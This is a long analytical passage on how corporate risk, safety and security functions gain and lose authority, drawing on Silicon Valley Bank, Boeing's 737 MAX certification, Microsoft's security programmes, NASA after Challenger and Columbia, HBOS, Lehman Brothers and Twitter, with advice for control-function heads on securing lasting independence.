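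Only one of the 31 findings was specifically about the bank's interest-rate models. Examiners issued it in November 2022, less than four months before the failure, and it wasn't one of the 12. Many of the others concerned matters such as passwords, suppliers and data protection. A director who saw only the total would have learned that the bank was badly run, but not that rising rates could wipe out its capital. A risk chief who reports to a board should therefore put the two or three findings that could destroy the company on a separate page.

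The supervisors rated the bank's management as satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, even though they repeatedly noted problems with its risk management. They relied partly on its strong profits and partly on the fact that it hadn't suffered losses so far. Managers at NASA came to accept damaged O-rings by the second kind of reasoning.

### Boeing employees who approve designs for the regulator

A US programme lets the FAA delegate part of aircraft certification to manufacturers such as Boeing. It is meant to protect independence by giving some of a company's own employees a legal role outside the company. For example, one Boeing engineer might prepare a safety analysis of a sensor, and another employee, also paid by Boeing, would check it against the regulations and approve it on the FAA's behalf.

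Under this arrangement, the person checking the analysis knows the aircraft and can often see problems before the design is final, whereas an outside inspector might need weeks to understand the same documents. The checker can also refuse approval with the regulator's authority, but a refusal could delay an aircraft that the checker's own managers want to deliver.

A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found an especially clear conflict of this kind at another aviation company, where an engineer named Kucera had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass. Kucera said this would "cross a line that should not be crossed".

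#### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft's automatic flight-control system, MCAS, could act on a false reading from a single sensor. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation in which the committee received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews.

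The staff found that Boeing's authorised representatives, the employees with delegated powers, had a conflict of interest built into their jobs. According to Business Jet Traveler, the staff documented several cases in which representatives didn't give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, for example, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately.

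Boeing also didn't tell the FAA about a test in which one of its pilots took about ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, but the House staff argued that it should have had one. An employee who only has a right to contact the regulator must decide whether a concern is worth the trouble it will cause. If the law requires disclosure, the employee can tell an angry manager that there was no choice.

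The unit with the delegated powers also had a Boeing executive at its head, the vice president for safety, security and compliance at the commercial aircraft division. A 2016 survey about undue pressure, which the House staff discuss, gave management at least some warning of a possible problem two years before the first crash. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on members of the unit.

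Besides delegation, the House staff blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, production pressure and poor oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, a fully independent representative who only checked compliance might also have approved the design.

#### What the reorganisation changed

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that, among other things, ordered an outside review of companies with delegated powers. In addition to its interviews, the panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted seven surveys, The Air Current reports.

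In its February 2024 report, the panel judged Boeing's reorganisation of the unit an improvement. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough ranking, which affects who the company sends home without pay when work is short. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), this opportunity for retaliation affected how well members could do their delegated work. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) reports that some members told the panel managers had treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them. Experienced people were also leaving the unit or retiring.

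Retaliation through pay is hard to prove. Suppose a unit member who earns $150,000 refuses to approve a design, and at the next review their manager gives them a 1% raise instead of 3%. The difference is $3,000 a year, or about $30,000 over ten years, and the manager never has to mention the refusal. Colleagues who hear about it may conclude that refusing to approve a design will hurt their pay. A policy against retaliation does little to prevent this if the same manager decides the raise.

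The panel also found that Boeing kept changing its safety training and procedures, which confused employees, and it saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety (Koenig, 2024). Repeatedly reorganising a unit can weaken protection, because people who don't know the current procedure for reporting pressure are less likely to use it.

In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking the completion of each one (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024)). That agreement doesn't guarantee that the recommendations will be carried out. For a unit member deciding in 2026 whether to refuse a design, how many are completed matters less than who will rank that person for the next raise or furlough.

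### Testing a protection before relying on it

The protections that worked in these cases mostly helped information reach directors. Silicon Valley Bank's risk reports got the limit breaches to a board committee, and examiners told the directors plainly in a letter that their oversight was inadequate. Boeing's reorganisation did somewhat more, since the panel judged it an improvement. The Risk Committee's power over the CRO's job was mainly formal, because the directors let the chief executive evaluate the CRO. Equifax did separate security from IT, but that gave the security team no control over whether anyone installed an update.

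Three failures can't show how often such protections prevent harm, but they suggest what the head of a control function should ask before trusting one. The head should ask when the committee last met them without the chief executive, who drafted their last pay review, and what happened to the pay and assignments of the last few people who refused an approval. A company with a working protection can answer these questions with dates and names.

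Candidates to head the function can negotiate these terms most easily before accepting the job, while the company is trying to hire them. The most useful terms are probably a private session at every committee meeting, a pay review written by the committee's chair, and a rule that the company can't dismiss the head without the committee's recorded agreement. Someone outside a product's management should set raises for the lower-level staff who approve that product.

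The company should also decide in advance what happens when the post is empty. It can name a deputy and require the board committee to approve any decision to loosen a limit, change a risk model or remove a hedge until a permanent successor starts. At Silicon Valley Bank, a rule that took effect when the CRO left would have covered the removal of the last hedges but not the earlier change to the deposit assumption. The rule would have needed to start in February, when the chief executive decided to replace the CRO, because an outgoing CRO is in a poor position to object. Even then, the committee might have approved every change, since it had already tolerated the limit breaches.

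## Turning an accident or enforcement action into lasting authority

The head of a control function will rarely persuade a company to change its pay rules or reporting lines in an ordinary quarter, but soon after an accident or a large fine, the company may approve the same changes in a week. The team Microsoft formed to check Windows for security flaws started with two or three people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In February 2002, a few months after computer worms had spread through Microsoft customers' systems, about 8,500 people stopped developing Windows and checked it for security flaws instead.

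### Why influence jumps and then fades

An accident can greatly raise executives' estimates of their company's risk. Suppose an executive thinks there is an 80% chance that the company's yearly risk of a serious break-in is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is 10%. The executive's overall estimate is 2.8%. A break-in is much more likely if the risk is 10%, so a single one should raise the estimate to 7.4%. A safeguard that had looked too expensive can then seem worth its cost.

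Some of the later fading is justified, because quiet years are weak evidence that the risk is low. But after ten quiet years, the executive should still put the yearly risk at about 5.4%, nearly twice the original figure, unless the company has become safer. A company that returns to its old budget after three years has probably forgotten the accident faster than the evidence warrants.

Companies also forget for more ordinary reasons. The executives who handled the crisis leave, a competitor launches something the company has to match, and staff who never saw the accident know the new rules only as a source of delay.

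### What to have ready, and what to ask for

Most of the work has to happen before the accident. Executives will want a plan within days, while the security chief is busy dealing with the accident. It is better to have three or four one-page proposals already on file, each with a cost and a named owner, and to update the costs twice a year.

Suppose an intruder steals $4 million through the service that pays refunds without checking who requested them. If the CISO proposes a training campaign, the chief executive will probably agree at once, because training is cheap and visible and takes no power from anyone. Executives will then feel that the company has responded. The CISO should therefore ask first for things that are hard to withdraw.

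| Request | What someone has to do to reverse it |
| --- | --- |
| An approval step built into the release software | Change a written policy and the software |
| A senior post with a right to attend certain meetings | Leave it empty, or give it to someone junior |
| Permanent staff and budget | Cut them in a budget round, where the function can object |
| A pay rule for product managers | Rewrite the pay plan, or pick a target that everyone meets |
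| Training or an awareness campaign | Nothing, since it lapses when people lose interest |

The CISO can also ask the board to schedule two reports on what the company has done, perhaps 12 and 24 months away. This is easy for directors to agree to during a crisis, and the reports return their attention to the subject when they would otherwise have stopped thinking about it.

### The worms, the memo and the pause

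Microsoft's security staff were unusually well prepared when the Code Red and Nimda worms struck in 2001, because two of them, Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, were already writing a book to answer the questions programmers kept asking them. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he spent two hours that December explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, then gave him a copy of the book. Gates had read it by the following Monday.

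The staff could also point to a trial run. Late in 2001, the group building .NET, a set of programming tools, stopped development to look for security bugs until it was satisfied with the product. Steve Lipner, who managed the security work, said in the 2002 *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that this involved between one and two thousand people. His team then planned the same thing for Windows. He said in the interview that the plan had approval "up through pretty senior levels" by December. Years later, however, he told Infosecurity Magazine that nobody had ever said yes or no.

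In a January 2002 memo, Gates told all Microsoft staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". In the last week of that month, about four people trained 8,500 others. Windows development stopped throughout February and March, and each file needed an individual developer's sign-off. The teams behind Office, SQL Server and several other products later stopped development for one to two months each.

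Lipner remembers the pause as chaotic, with the trainers barely ahead of the developers. He thinks one of the biggest mistakes was trying to turn developers into penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking the software, because most developers were never going to be good at it. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reports that Gates told customers Microsoft had spent more than $100 million on security in six months, and that most of the money went to the pause. The expense probably helped convince staff that the memo was serious.

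### Making the process mandatory

The pause gave the security team a lot of influence, but only for two months. The more lasting gain came in 2004, when Lipner's team asked senior executives to make security work compulsory for nearly every product. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, said the company would do it and wouldn't discuss it further. The Security Development Lifecycle took effect that July.

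*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what changed for a product team. At the planning stage, the team had to ask for a security adviser, whom staff called a "security buddy". During design, it listed what an attacker might want and how they could get at it. Programmers then ran automated tools over the code and reviewed it by hand. Two to six months before the software was finished, the central security team carried out a Final Security Review, which included rechecking bugs that the product team had decided were harmless. The review gave the product team and top management an overall judgment on whether the software was ready for customers, rather than a simple pass or fail, so managers still had a decision to make.

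Microsoft didn't quite follow the advice to ask for permanent powers first. It began with a memo and a mass training session, and took two and a half years to reach the mandate. But more worms, including Slammer and Blaster, kept executives interested in the meantime, and by 2004 the security team also had results to show them.

### Did the products become safer?

*Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reports that Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, the first version built with most of the new process. Across all products, the yearly number of bulletins fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004. The part of Windows Server that runs websites, which Code Red had attacked, needed one bulletin in its first two years.

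These figures are encouraging, but Microsoft decided what deserved a bulletin, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. Lipner and Howard said it was too early for firm conclusions. A test by the researcher Dan Kaminsky is somewhat better evidence because he didn't work for Microsoft. He fed malformed files to different versions of Office and found almost a hundred bugs in the 2003 version and seven in the 2010 version. Other things changed in those seven years, including the tools available to every programmer, but the process probably did remove many coding errors.

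### How security lost its priority at Microsoft

In 2014 Microsoft closed the separate unit that ran the initiative Gates had launched. Some of its staff were among 2,100 people the company laid off, SecurityWeek reported, and most of the rest moved into the cloud division or the legal department. Scott Charney, who ran the unit, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) that he had designed the change and that his team would keep control of the mandatory process across the company. He wanted security staff closer to the engineers building cloud services, which was a reasonable aim, but the cloud division was also under the most pressure to grow.

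The team that handled reports of flaws in released products had been losing influence too. Former members told ProPublica that product groups listened to them after Gates's memo, but less and less over time. The company based product managers' pay on releasing new features. One former employee said that people on Azure, the cloud service, got promotions for launching something new and never for fixing "a bunch of security bugs". The understaffed team received hundreds or thousands of reports a month, so it learned to look for reasons to close them.

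One of the rejected warnings concerned a flaw that let intruders pose as legitimate users of cloud services. Andrew Harris, the employee who found it, says he pressed Microsoft to act for several years and left in August 2020. The SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used the flaw, became public within months of his departure. Harris now works for a competitor, but former colleagues supported his account. Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings but said it had reviewed the issue several times and reached the same view as the rest of the industry.

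In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, which led to an official inquiry. The hackers had a signing key, a secret code that lets its holder create passes to other people's accounts. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But after a large outage that year, the company stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it hadn't finished building a system to replace them automatically. It also had no alarm to flag old keys.

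The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The board, a US government body, quoted Gates's memo at length and said the company had drifted from it. It wanted the chief executive and directors to oversee a public plan with dates, and suggested that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new features until it had made substantial security improvements. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority, almost the same instruction Gates had given 22 years earlier.

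### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced its new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the board reported. It has more structure than the 2002 campaign. SecurityWeek describes a governance council of deputy CISOs, each responsible for an area such as cloud services or gaming. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) also lists stronger performance expectations for staff among the ways the company is trying to put security first.

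Those expectations matter most if ProPublica's sources are right about why influence faded. But they could still have little effect if nearly everyone gets a satisfactory mark for security, because launching a feature would then remain the better way to get promoted.

By April 2025 Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months into the programme, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work, compared with about 1,400 for the Windows pause. The company had grown much larger between the two efforts, but the comparison suggests how much work it takes to rebuild neglected systems.

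In the July 2026 report, Microsoft counts three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, so if that number hasn't changed, ten are further behind. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that a login method that resists fake websites now protects 99.97% of its combinations of users and devices. That is a real improvement, but an intruder may need only one unprotected combination, and at that rate there would be 300 in every million.

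Almost all the published figures count safeguards rather than break-ins, so they are good evidence that Microsoft has done a lot of work, but they can't show how much safer its customers are. Geller (2026) reports in *Accountability, oversight and AI* that company leaders say they are seeing results, and the leaders may well be right.

In February 2026 Microsoft replaced its head of security, Charlie Bell, with Hayete Gallot, who had run customer experience for Google's cloud business. Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, took this as a sign that the company now prioritized selling security products over making its own products secure. Nadella (2026), in *Updates in two of our core priorities*, said he and Bell had planned the change for some time because Bell wanted to return to engineering. Gallot reports directly to the chief executive, so the post kept its rank. One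 appointment is weak evidence either way. Better evidence would be whether product managers lose pay when they neglect security.

### NASA's safety office after Challenger

NASA is a public agency funded by Congress, but it still had launch dates to meet, and its safety staff lost influence after a reform in much the same way.

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident recommended that NASA set up a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programs it checked. In 1986, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported to the agency's top official. The shuttle then flew 87 times without losing a crew, and the redesigned booster joint never caused another accident.

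The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August that safety staff had attended the important meetings but hadn't seriously challenged what they heard.

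The Columbia board also concluded that NASA had never really carried out the earlier recommendation. The headquarters office could write policy, but it had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, whose funding came from programs and space centers. During the 1990s NASA cut the shuttle's workforce and handed more of the work to a contractor. By 2003 managers were trying to finish a stage of the space station by February 2004, and some had a screensaver that counted down to that date.

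The Columbia board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so a shuttle manager could no longer decide that falling foam was routine.

NASA first gave the role to its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and health staff, who can appeal outside the program they are checking. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both formally recorded their opposition to the next shuttle launch because of the risk from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved it anyway. The two officials chose not to appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Unlike the engineers who opposed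 the Challenger launch, they had been able to get their objection to the person making the decision.

The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia without another loss are weak evidence that the reform improved safety. The program had lost two of its first 113 flights, and at that rate 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68% likely with no improvement.

### Bank risk officers after the failures of 2023

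The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and others in 2023 also raised the standing of risk officers at banks that survived. In July 2024, the Risk Management Association (RMA) surveyed 177 senior risk officers, most of them in North America. RMA's *Rising to the Risks of a Changed Industry* reports that 46% had become more involved in setting their bank's strategy because of the crisis, and that supervisors were holding 84% of the banks to a higher standard than before.

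CROs didn't always get the staff they needed for the new role. 56% named competing priorities, such as answering regulators' questions, as an obstacle to a larger part in strategy, and 55% named a lack of resources. One respondent said that the CRO now had a seat at every executive table, but credited this to successes such as stopping a launch that lacked a real-time fraud system.

Some of the outside pressure has since eased. In 2024, two-thirds of the RMA's respondents expected scrutiny to increase over the following year. EY/IIF's *Shifting priorities*, a global survey from 2026, instead reports a perceived loosening of oversight in some markets and tightening in others, although legal requirements had mostly stayed the same. One risk chief welcomed the change because meetings that used to be about regulation were now about growing the business. The survey also found more CROs planning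 to cut staff or slow hiring, mainly because they expected AI to take over administrative work.

Both surveys rely on what risk officers say about themselves, and they covered different groups of banks. They can't show whether a CRO who joined the strategy discussions in 2023 has stopped anything since.

### Which gains lasted

| Gain | Did it survive? | Could it still change decisions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
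| Gates's instruction to choose security (2002) | Nadella had to repeat it in 2024 | Less and less, according to former staff |
| Microsoft's mandatory process (2004) | Yes, with many revisions | Probably for new code, but old keys and systems still went neglected |
| NASA's headquarters safety office (1986) | Yes | Only weakly by 2003 |
| NASA's technical authority (after 2003) | Yes, in a changed form | It could take an objection to the top, where the administrator could overrule it |
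| Bank CROs' larger role in strategy (2023) | Too early to tell | Unknown |

Microsoft's process probably lasted because it became part of how programmers worked. They used its tools every week, and the security team revised it every six months at first and then every year. Lipner argues in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software* that it succeeded largely because his team focused on helping developers. He also warned his eventual successor against adding requirements that don't work. Microsoft had about 30,000 people in development, so a rule that takes each of them an hour a year uses about 17 years of work. Useless rules also give product managers a good argument for removing useful ones.

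But a procedure can survive while the people behind it lose influence. The process set out what teams had to do before a release, but fixing flaws in older products still meant persuading a manager whose pay depended on something else. Similarly, NASA's safety office had a secure place on the organisation chart but didn't control the money. Neither reform changed the incentive that had caused the trouble. A CISO with a choice after an accident should probably try hardest for control over budgets and some influence on product managers' pay, even though a new department is easier to announce.

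### Preparing for the last accident

Critics say post-accident reforms protect a company against the accident it has already had, and there is a good deal of truth in this. NASA fixed the booster joint and then lost another shuttle to a foam strike. Microsoft became much better at finding coding errors, but the hackers who breached it in 2023 relied partly on an old key that nobody had replaced. Charney had warned in 2014 that processes designed for boxed software with a three-year release cycle weren't enough for cloud services. In the 2026 bank survey, 86% of CROs put cybersecurity and technology among their five most pressing risks. Only 20% included liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals, and 14% named the type of interest-rate risk that had damaged Silicon Valley Bank. A bank that spent all its new money on preventing another run on deposits would have prepared for a problem that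 most CROs no longer consider urgent. They could be wrong, since few of them foresaw the last run.

Fixing the last fault is still worth doing when the same thing could happen again, but it is a mistake to fix only that fault. After Columbia, NASA's reformers wanted authority over every technical requirement. A right to inspect foam would have been much easier to get but much less useful, because the holders of the broader authority could have used it against dangers nobody had thought of yet.

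Investigators may also get the cause wrong, which is another reason to ask for general powers. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the stolen key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It later found no such file containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. Replacing keys automatically every month would have helped however they got it, because a key stolen in 2021 would have been useless by 2023.

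A company can also act on an accident at another company. The same hackers had links to attacks on Google and more than 20 other companies in 2009, and on the security firm RSA in 2011. Google responded by rebuilding its login systems, with automatic key replacement where possible, and the board found that every other major cloud provider had worked on the problem too. Microsoft's security staff therefore had two public examples they could cite more than a decade before the theft. After a break-in at a competitor, a CISO can take a proposal to the next executive meeting, while the chief executive is still asking whether it could happen at their own company.

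## Recognising that the function has been sidelined, and what can be done then

Executives who regret the authority they gave a control function after an accident seldom abolish the function, because sidelining it is easier. They leave it in place but remove its access, staff or influence on decisions. Directors and regulators may not notice, because the organisation chart looks the same and the monthly reports keep arriving. The function's own staff can also be slow to notice, because each step usually comes with a plausible reason.

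Unusually detailed reports show how the function was sidelined at two banks that failed in the autumn of 2008. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the British regulators FCA and PRA, covers HBOS, the bank formed when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), by the examiner in the bankruptcy case, covers the US investment bank Lehman Brothers.

### Five signs

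| Sign | Where it appeared | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion from meetings | HBOS's first risk director said nobody invited her team when executives questioned the divisions' plans | The real decision happens at another meeting, which the function does attend |
| Limits raised when reached | Lehman raised its firm-wide risk limit after a property deal broke it | The company has more capital and can afford larger losses |
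| Posts given to people without the expertise, or left empty | HBOS had three non-specialist risk directors in three years, and Lehman had no head of market risk in 2007 or 2008 | Good candidates are scarce, or the new head has expert deputies |
| Budgets refused | A senior HBOS risk officer told the regulator that the board had deliberately kept resources short | Every department is short of money that year |
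| Objectors moved | HBOS, Lehman and Twitter each removed a senior person who had raised concerns | The person was bad at the job |

A single sign is weak evidence, since innocent explanations are common. Silicon Valley Bank's vacant risk post, for example, probably did less harm than it seemed to. It helps to check whether the same thing happened to the business line. Vacancies on the safety team mean little if the company froze hiring everywhere, but much more if the sales department grew by a fifth in the same year.

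Decisions about limits are probably the easiest sign to count, and the yearly check on which side has been giving way already covers them. If a trading business reached its limit ten times in two years and the company raised it nine times, anyone who knew what the traders wanted could have predicted nine of the ten outcomes without asking the risk department.

### How HBOS weakened its risk function

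HBOS was a fairly simple bank that lent too much to companies and property developers, then did the same in Ireland and Australia. A parliamentary commission put its losses from 2008 to 2011 at about £25 billion on corporate loans, £14.5 billion in Ireland and Australia, and £7.2 billion in the treasury division (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"*, 2013). The commission concluded that these losses would have made the bank insolvent if Lloyds and the taxpayer hadn't rescued it.

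Each division had its own risk staff, who reported to its head and were paid partly on its performance. A central team called Group Risk was supposed to challenge them. The commission's report, which Bright Law's *Case study* quotes at length, found that Group Risk had low status compared with the divisions. Its successive directors lacked experience in risk and knew that their next promotion would come from elsewhere in the bank.

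HBOS created the post of Group Risk Director in January 2005 and gave it to Jo Dawson, whose background was in sales. Her successors, Dan Watkins and Peter Hickman, weren't risk specialists either, and none of the three stayed longer than 18 months. James Crosby, the chief executive, told the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, that Dawson had to succeed so that she could use the job as "a launch pad for a more senior role". A risk director who hopes to run a division soon has a good reason not to annoy the heads of divisions.

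The bank had hired a headhunter to find outside candidates. It chose an internal candidate because of the "significant difference in cost", after the FSA had accepted a favorable outside review of the bank's risk management. By the end of 2005, the bank's three most senior and best-qualified risk people had all left. Dawson did have technical specialists under her, and the regulator thought at the time that this was enough.

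Dawson later described her role as "not an authority, it was an influence". Andy Hornby, who succeeded Crosby in 2006, said the risk director and the finance director did the most to coordinate how much risk the divisions planned to take. Dawson disputed this, saying her team had little involvement and was not invited to the "challenge meetings" where the chief executive and finance director went through each division's draft plan.

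In May 2006 a risk committee at HBOS asked how much the whole bank had lent against property, and several businesses couldn't say. The committee first wanted the problem to go to the bank's top executives as a group. In July the figures still had many gaps, and the committee sent them to Hornby and the finance director to feed into the planning round instead. The resulting business plan had no strategy for improving the data. HBOS also regularly raised limits that it was about to breach, and the FCA and PRA found no record of the board questioning this.

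A heavy workload is poor evidence that a function has influence. Group Risk was busy throughout, but from 2006 it spent more and more of its time on new capital rules and an FSA programme about treating customers fairly, which left less time for checking what the divisions were doing. Outsiders' good opinions of a function are not much better as evidence. The chairman of the audit committee called Watkins the best head of risk he had seen at HBOS, and in 2006 the FSA also thought the function was improving.

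The two investigations differ somewhat on how deliberate the weakness of Group Risk was. The commission called it "a matter of design, not accident" and blamed Crosby, Hornby and especially the chairman, Lord Stevenson. The regulators described something closer to neglect, in which well-regarded managers moved on from the job too soon to become good at it. The effect on Group Risk's staff was much the same. Hickman said the function challenged the retail division far more effectively than it challenged the corporate division, which made the biggest losses.

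### Two accounts of Paul Moore's dismissal

In 2004 Paul Moore ran the part of the central risk team that checked whether HBOS was following the FSA's rules. *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reprints the memo in which he gave members of Parliament his account of events. Moore says his team found that the sales culture had got out of control. He says he told the board to consider how much sales growth was achievable without putting customers and staff at risk, and that the company secretary left the comment out of the minutes.

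Moore reported to Mike Ellis, the finance director. He says Ellis reprimanded him for suggesting that someone in his job needed a direct line to the non-executive directors. Ellis reprimanded him again when he circulated the full version of a critical report that had gone missing from the audit committee's papers, although the committee's chairman thanked him for it.

In November 2004 HBOS told Moore he was redundant. Crosby wrote that the decision was "mine and mine alone". Moore took his case to the FSA in December and made a legal claim. HBOS settled the claim in mid-2005 for what he calls substantial damages, on condition that he kept quiet. He spoke publicly in February 2009. Crosby, by then the FSA's deputy chairman, resigned from the regulator, as *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* reports.

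HBOS's account rests largely on an inquiry by the accountancy firm KPMG, which interviewed 28 people for about 80 hours in early 2005. KPMG found that Moore had strengthened his team but hadn't cleared up confusion about its purpose, and that the team's relationships with the people it dealt with had deteriorated. It concluded that the quality of Moore's relationships was a key reason the bank asked him to leave, and saw no evidence that he had lost his job for doing it too well. According to the journalist Fraser, Crosby later told the parliamentary commission that HBOS had in no way removed Moore for being "a source of challenge".

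KPMG was an awkward choice because it was HBOS's auditor and Moore was a former KPMG partner. The FCA and PRA called the appointment inappropriate even by the standards of the time, but noted that Moore hadn't objected at the outset and that the work appeared comprehensive. Moore says KPMG failed to interview key witnesses, while Crosby, the chief executive, complained that it had interviewed "far too many people for far too long". His complaint is mild evidence that KPMG wasn't simply doing what he wanted.

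The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. KPMG relied heavily on strong criticism of Moore from the non-executive directors and senior executives. But a compliance chief who challenges executives will often get on badly with them, whether he is tactless or right, so bad relationships don't show which he was. Moore quotes a director who praised "an excellent year all round" for his team three weeks after Moore learned he was losing his job. But Moore also told the FSA that he had good relations with every division except retail, which would also fit a personal clash with a few people there. I would put little weight on any confident account of why he was dismissed.

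Moore's warnings were mostly about selling in the retail division, but the losses that sank HBOS came from elsewhere. He may well have been right about the sales culture and the bank growing too fast for its controls without having foreseen how it would fail.

### Lehman's movable limits

Lehman's main risk limit was its "risk appetite", the amount it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. In 2006 it decided to hold far more property, corporate loans and private equity as its own investments. It had previously bought such assets mostly to sell on, and they were hard to sell in a bad market. For its 2007 financial year, Lehman raised the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion, although Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion. It also changed how it calculated the limit. Under the old method, the new figure would have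 been several hundred million dollars lower.

In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment, the property company Archstone. The bankruptcy examiner told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) that executives knew beforehand the deal would break the bank's risk limit. They went ahead and then raised the limit. By October the bank was more than 20% over the new limit, and at the end of the year it raised the limit again. Lehman also had a limit on the size of any single deal, but managers decided in late 2006 not to enforce it because it was losing them business. By July 2007 about 30 deals had exceeded it.

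Lehman's staffing of the risk function also suggested that the function had been sidelined. In an appendix to the main report, Valukas records that the top job in market risk was vacant throughout 2007 and 2008, and the top job in credit risk from August 2006 to June 2007. In those years the risk function reported to the head of a business line, although a federal rule required it to be independent. Financial Training Partners, a much weaker source than the examiner, says Lehman replaced Antoncic in the third quarter of 2007 with its chief financial officer, who had no experience in risk management. Antoncic had resisted the higher limit the year before, but that doesn't prove Lehman replaced her because of it.

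Lehman's risk models seem to have worked. The examiner found that they correctly showed excessive risk, and that managers chose to disregard them. The exception was the stress tests, which estimated losses in a crisis but left out commercial property and private equity. In 2008, staff ran experimental tests that included those assets and estimated losses of $9.4 billion in one case and $13.4 billion in another. The tests that Lehman shared with its US regulator, the SEC, had never shown losses as high as $4 billion.

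### Peiter Zatko's complaint about Twitter

Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, recruited the well-known security expert Peiter Zatko in 2020, after hackers took over the accounts of world leaders to run a Bitcoin scam. According to Security Management, Twitter fired Zatko in January 2022, two months after Dorsey left.

That July, Zatko sent a complaint to the SEC and other US authorities about the company's security and the truthfulness of its statements to users, shareholders and regulators. His allegations included that someone had scrubbed a consultant's report to hide how serious the problems were. The complaint became public in August. Twitter told CNN (2022) that it had fired him for "ineffective leadership and poor performance", and that his account was inaccurate and timed to do harm. Sentinel Colorado reports that his lawyers said the stated reason was false.

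As with Moore, one would expect the company to say that the person performed badly whether or not they did. The timing suggests that a security chief whose standing depends on one executive can lose it when that executive leaves. It would be sensible to put the important powers into written policy while the executive is still there, and to check for the other signs of sidelining when they leave.

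### Going to the directors

Directors can restore a function's access or budget without involving anyone outside the company, so they are usually the right people to approach first. Moore's experience suggests putting the warning in writing before the meeting. When he complained that the comment was missing from the minutes, Ellis replied that they didn't need to repeat what was already in the agenda papers. A one-page paper sent a week earlier would have been on record regardless of what the company secretary wrote down.

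It also matters which director the risk chief approaches. HBOS paid its chairman partly for performance, and said in its 2007 accounts that it no longer considered him independent. Few of its non-executive directors understood corporate banking. A risk chief in that position would do better to approach a director who has worked in the bank's riskiest business, and should make a request that the director can get a yes or no answer to, such as a seat at planning meetings or a rule that only the board can raise a risk limit.

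Threatening directors with personal liability probably won't work, at least in the United States. Lehman's directors heard about the rising risk at every board meeting, along with assurances that management was handling it. Valukas found no viable legal claim against them, because the law of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, lets directors rely on management's reports. He also found no viable claim against senior officers over the broken limits, because they had expected the deals to make money and Lehman had set the limits itself.

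### Telling a regulator

A regulator can force a company to respond, but the company may respond only to the narrow complaint. After Moore came forward, the FSA delayed its approval of Dawson and made sure HBOS commissioned an outside inquiry. It approved her once it heard KPMG's preliminary findings in March 2005, and closed the case in May.

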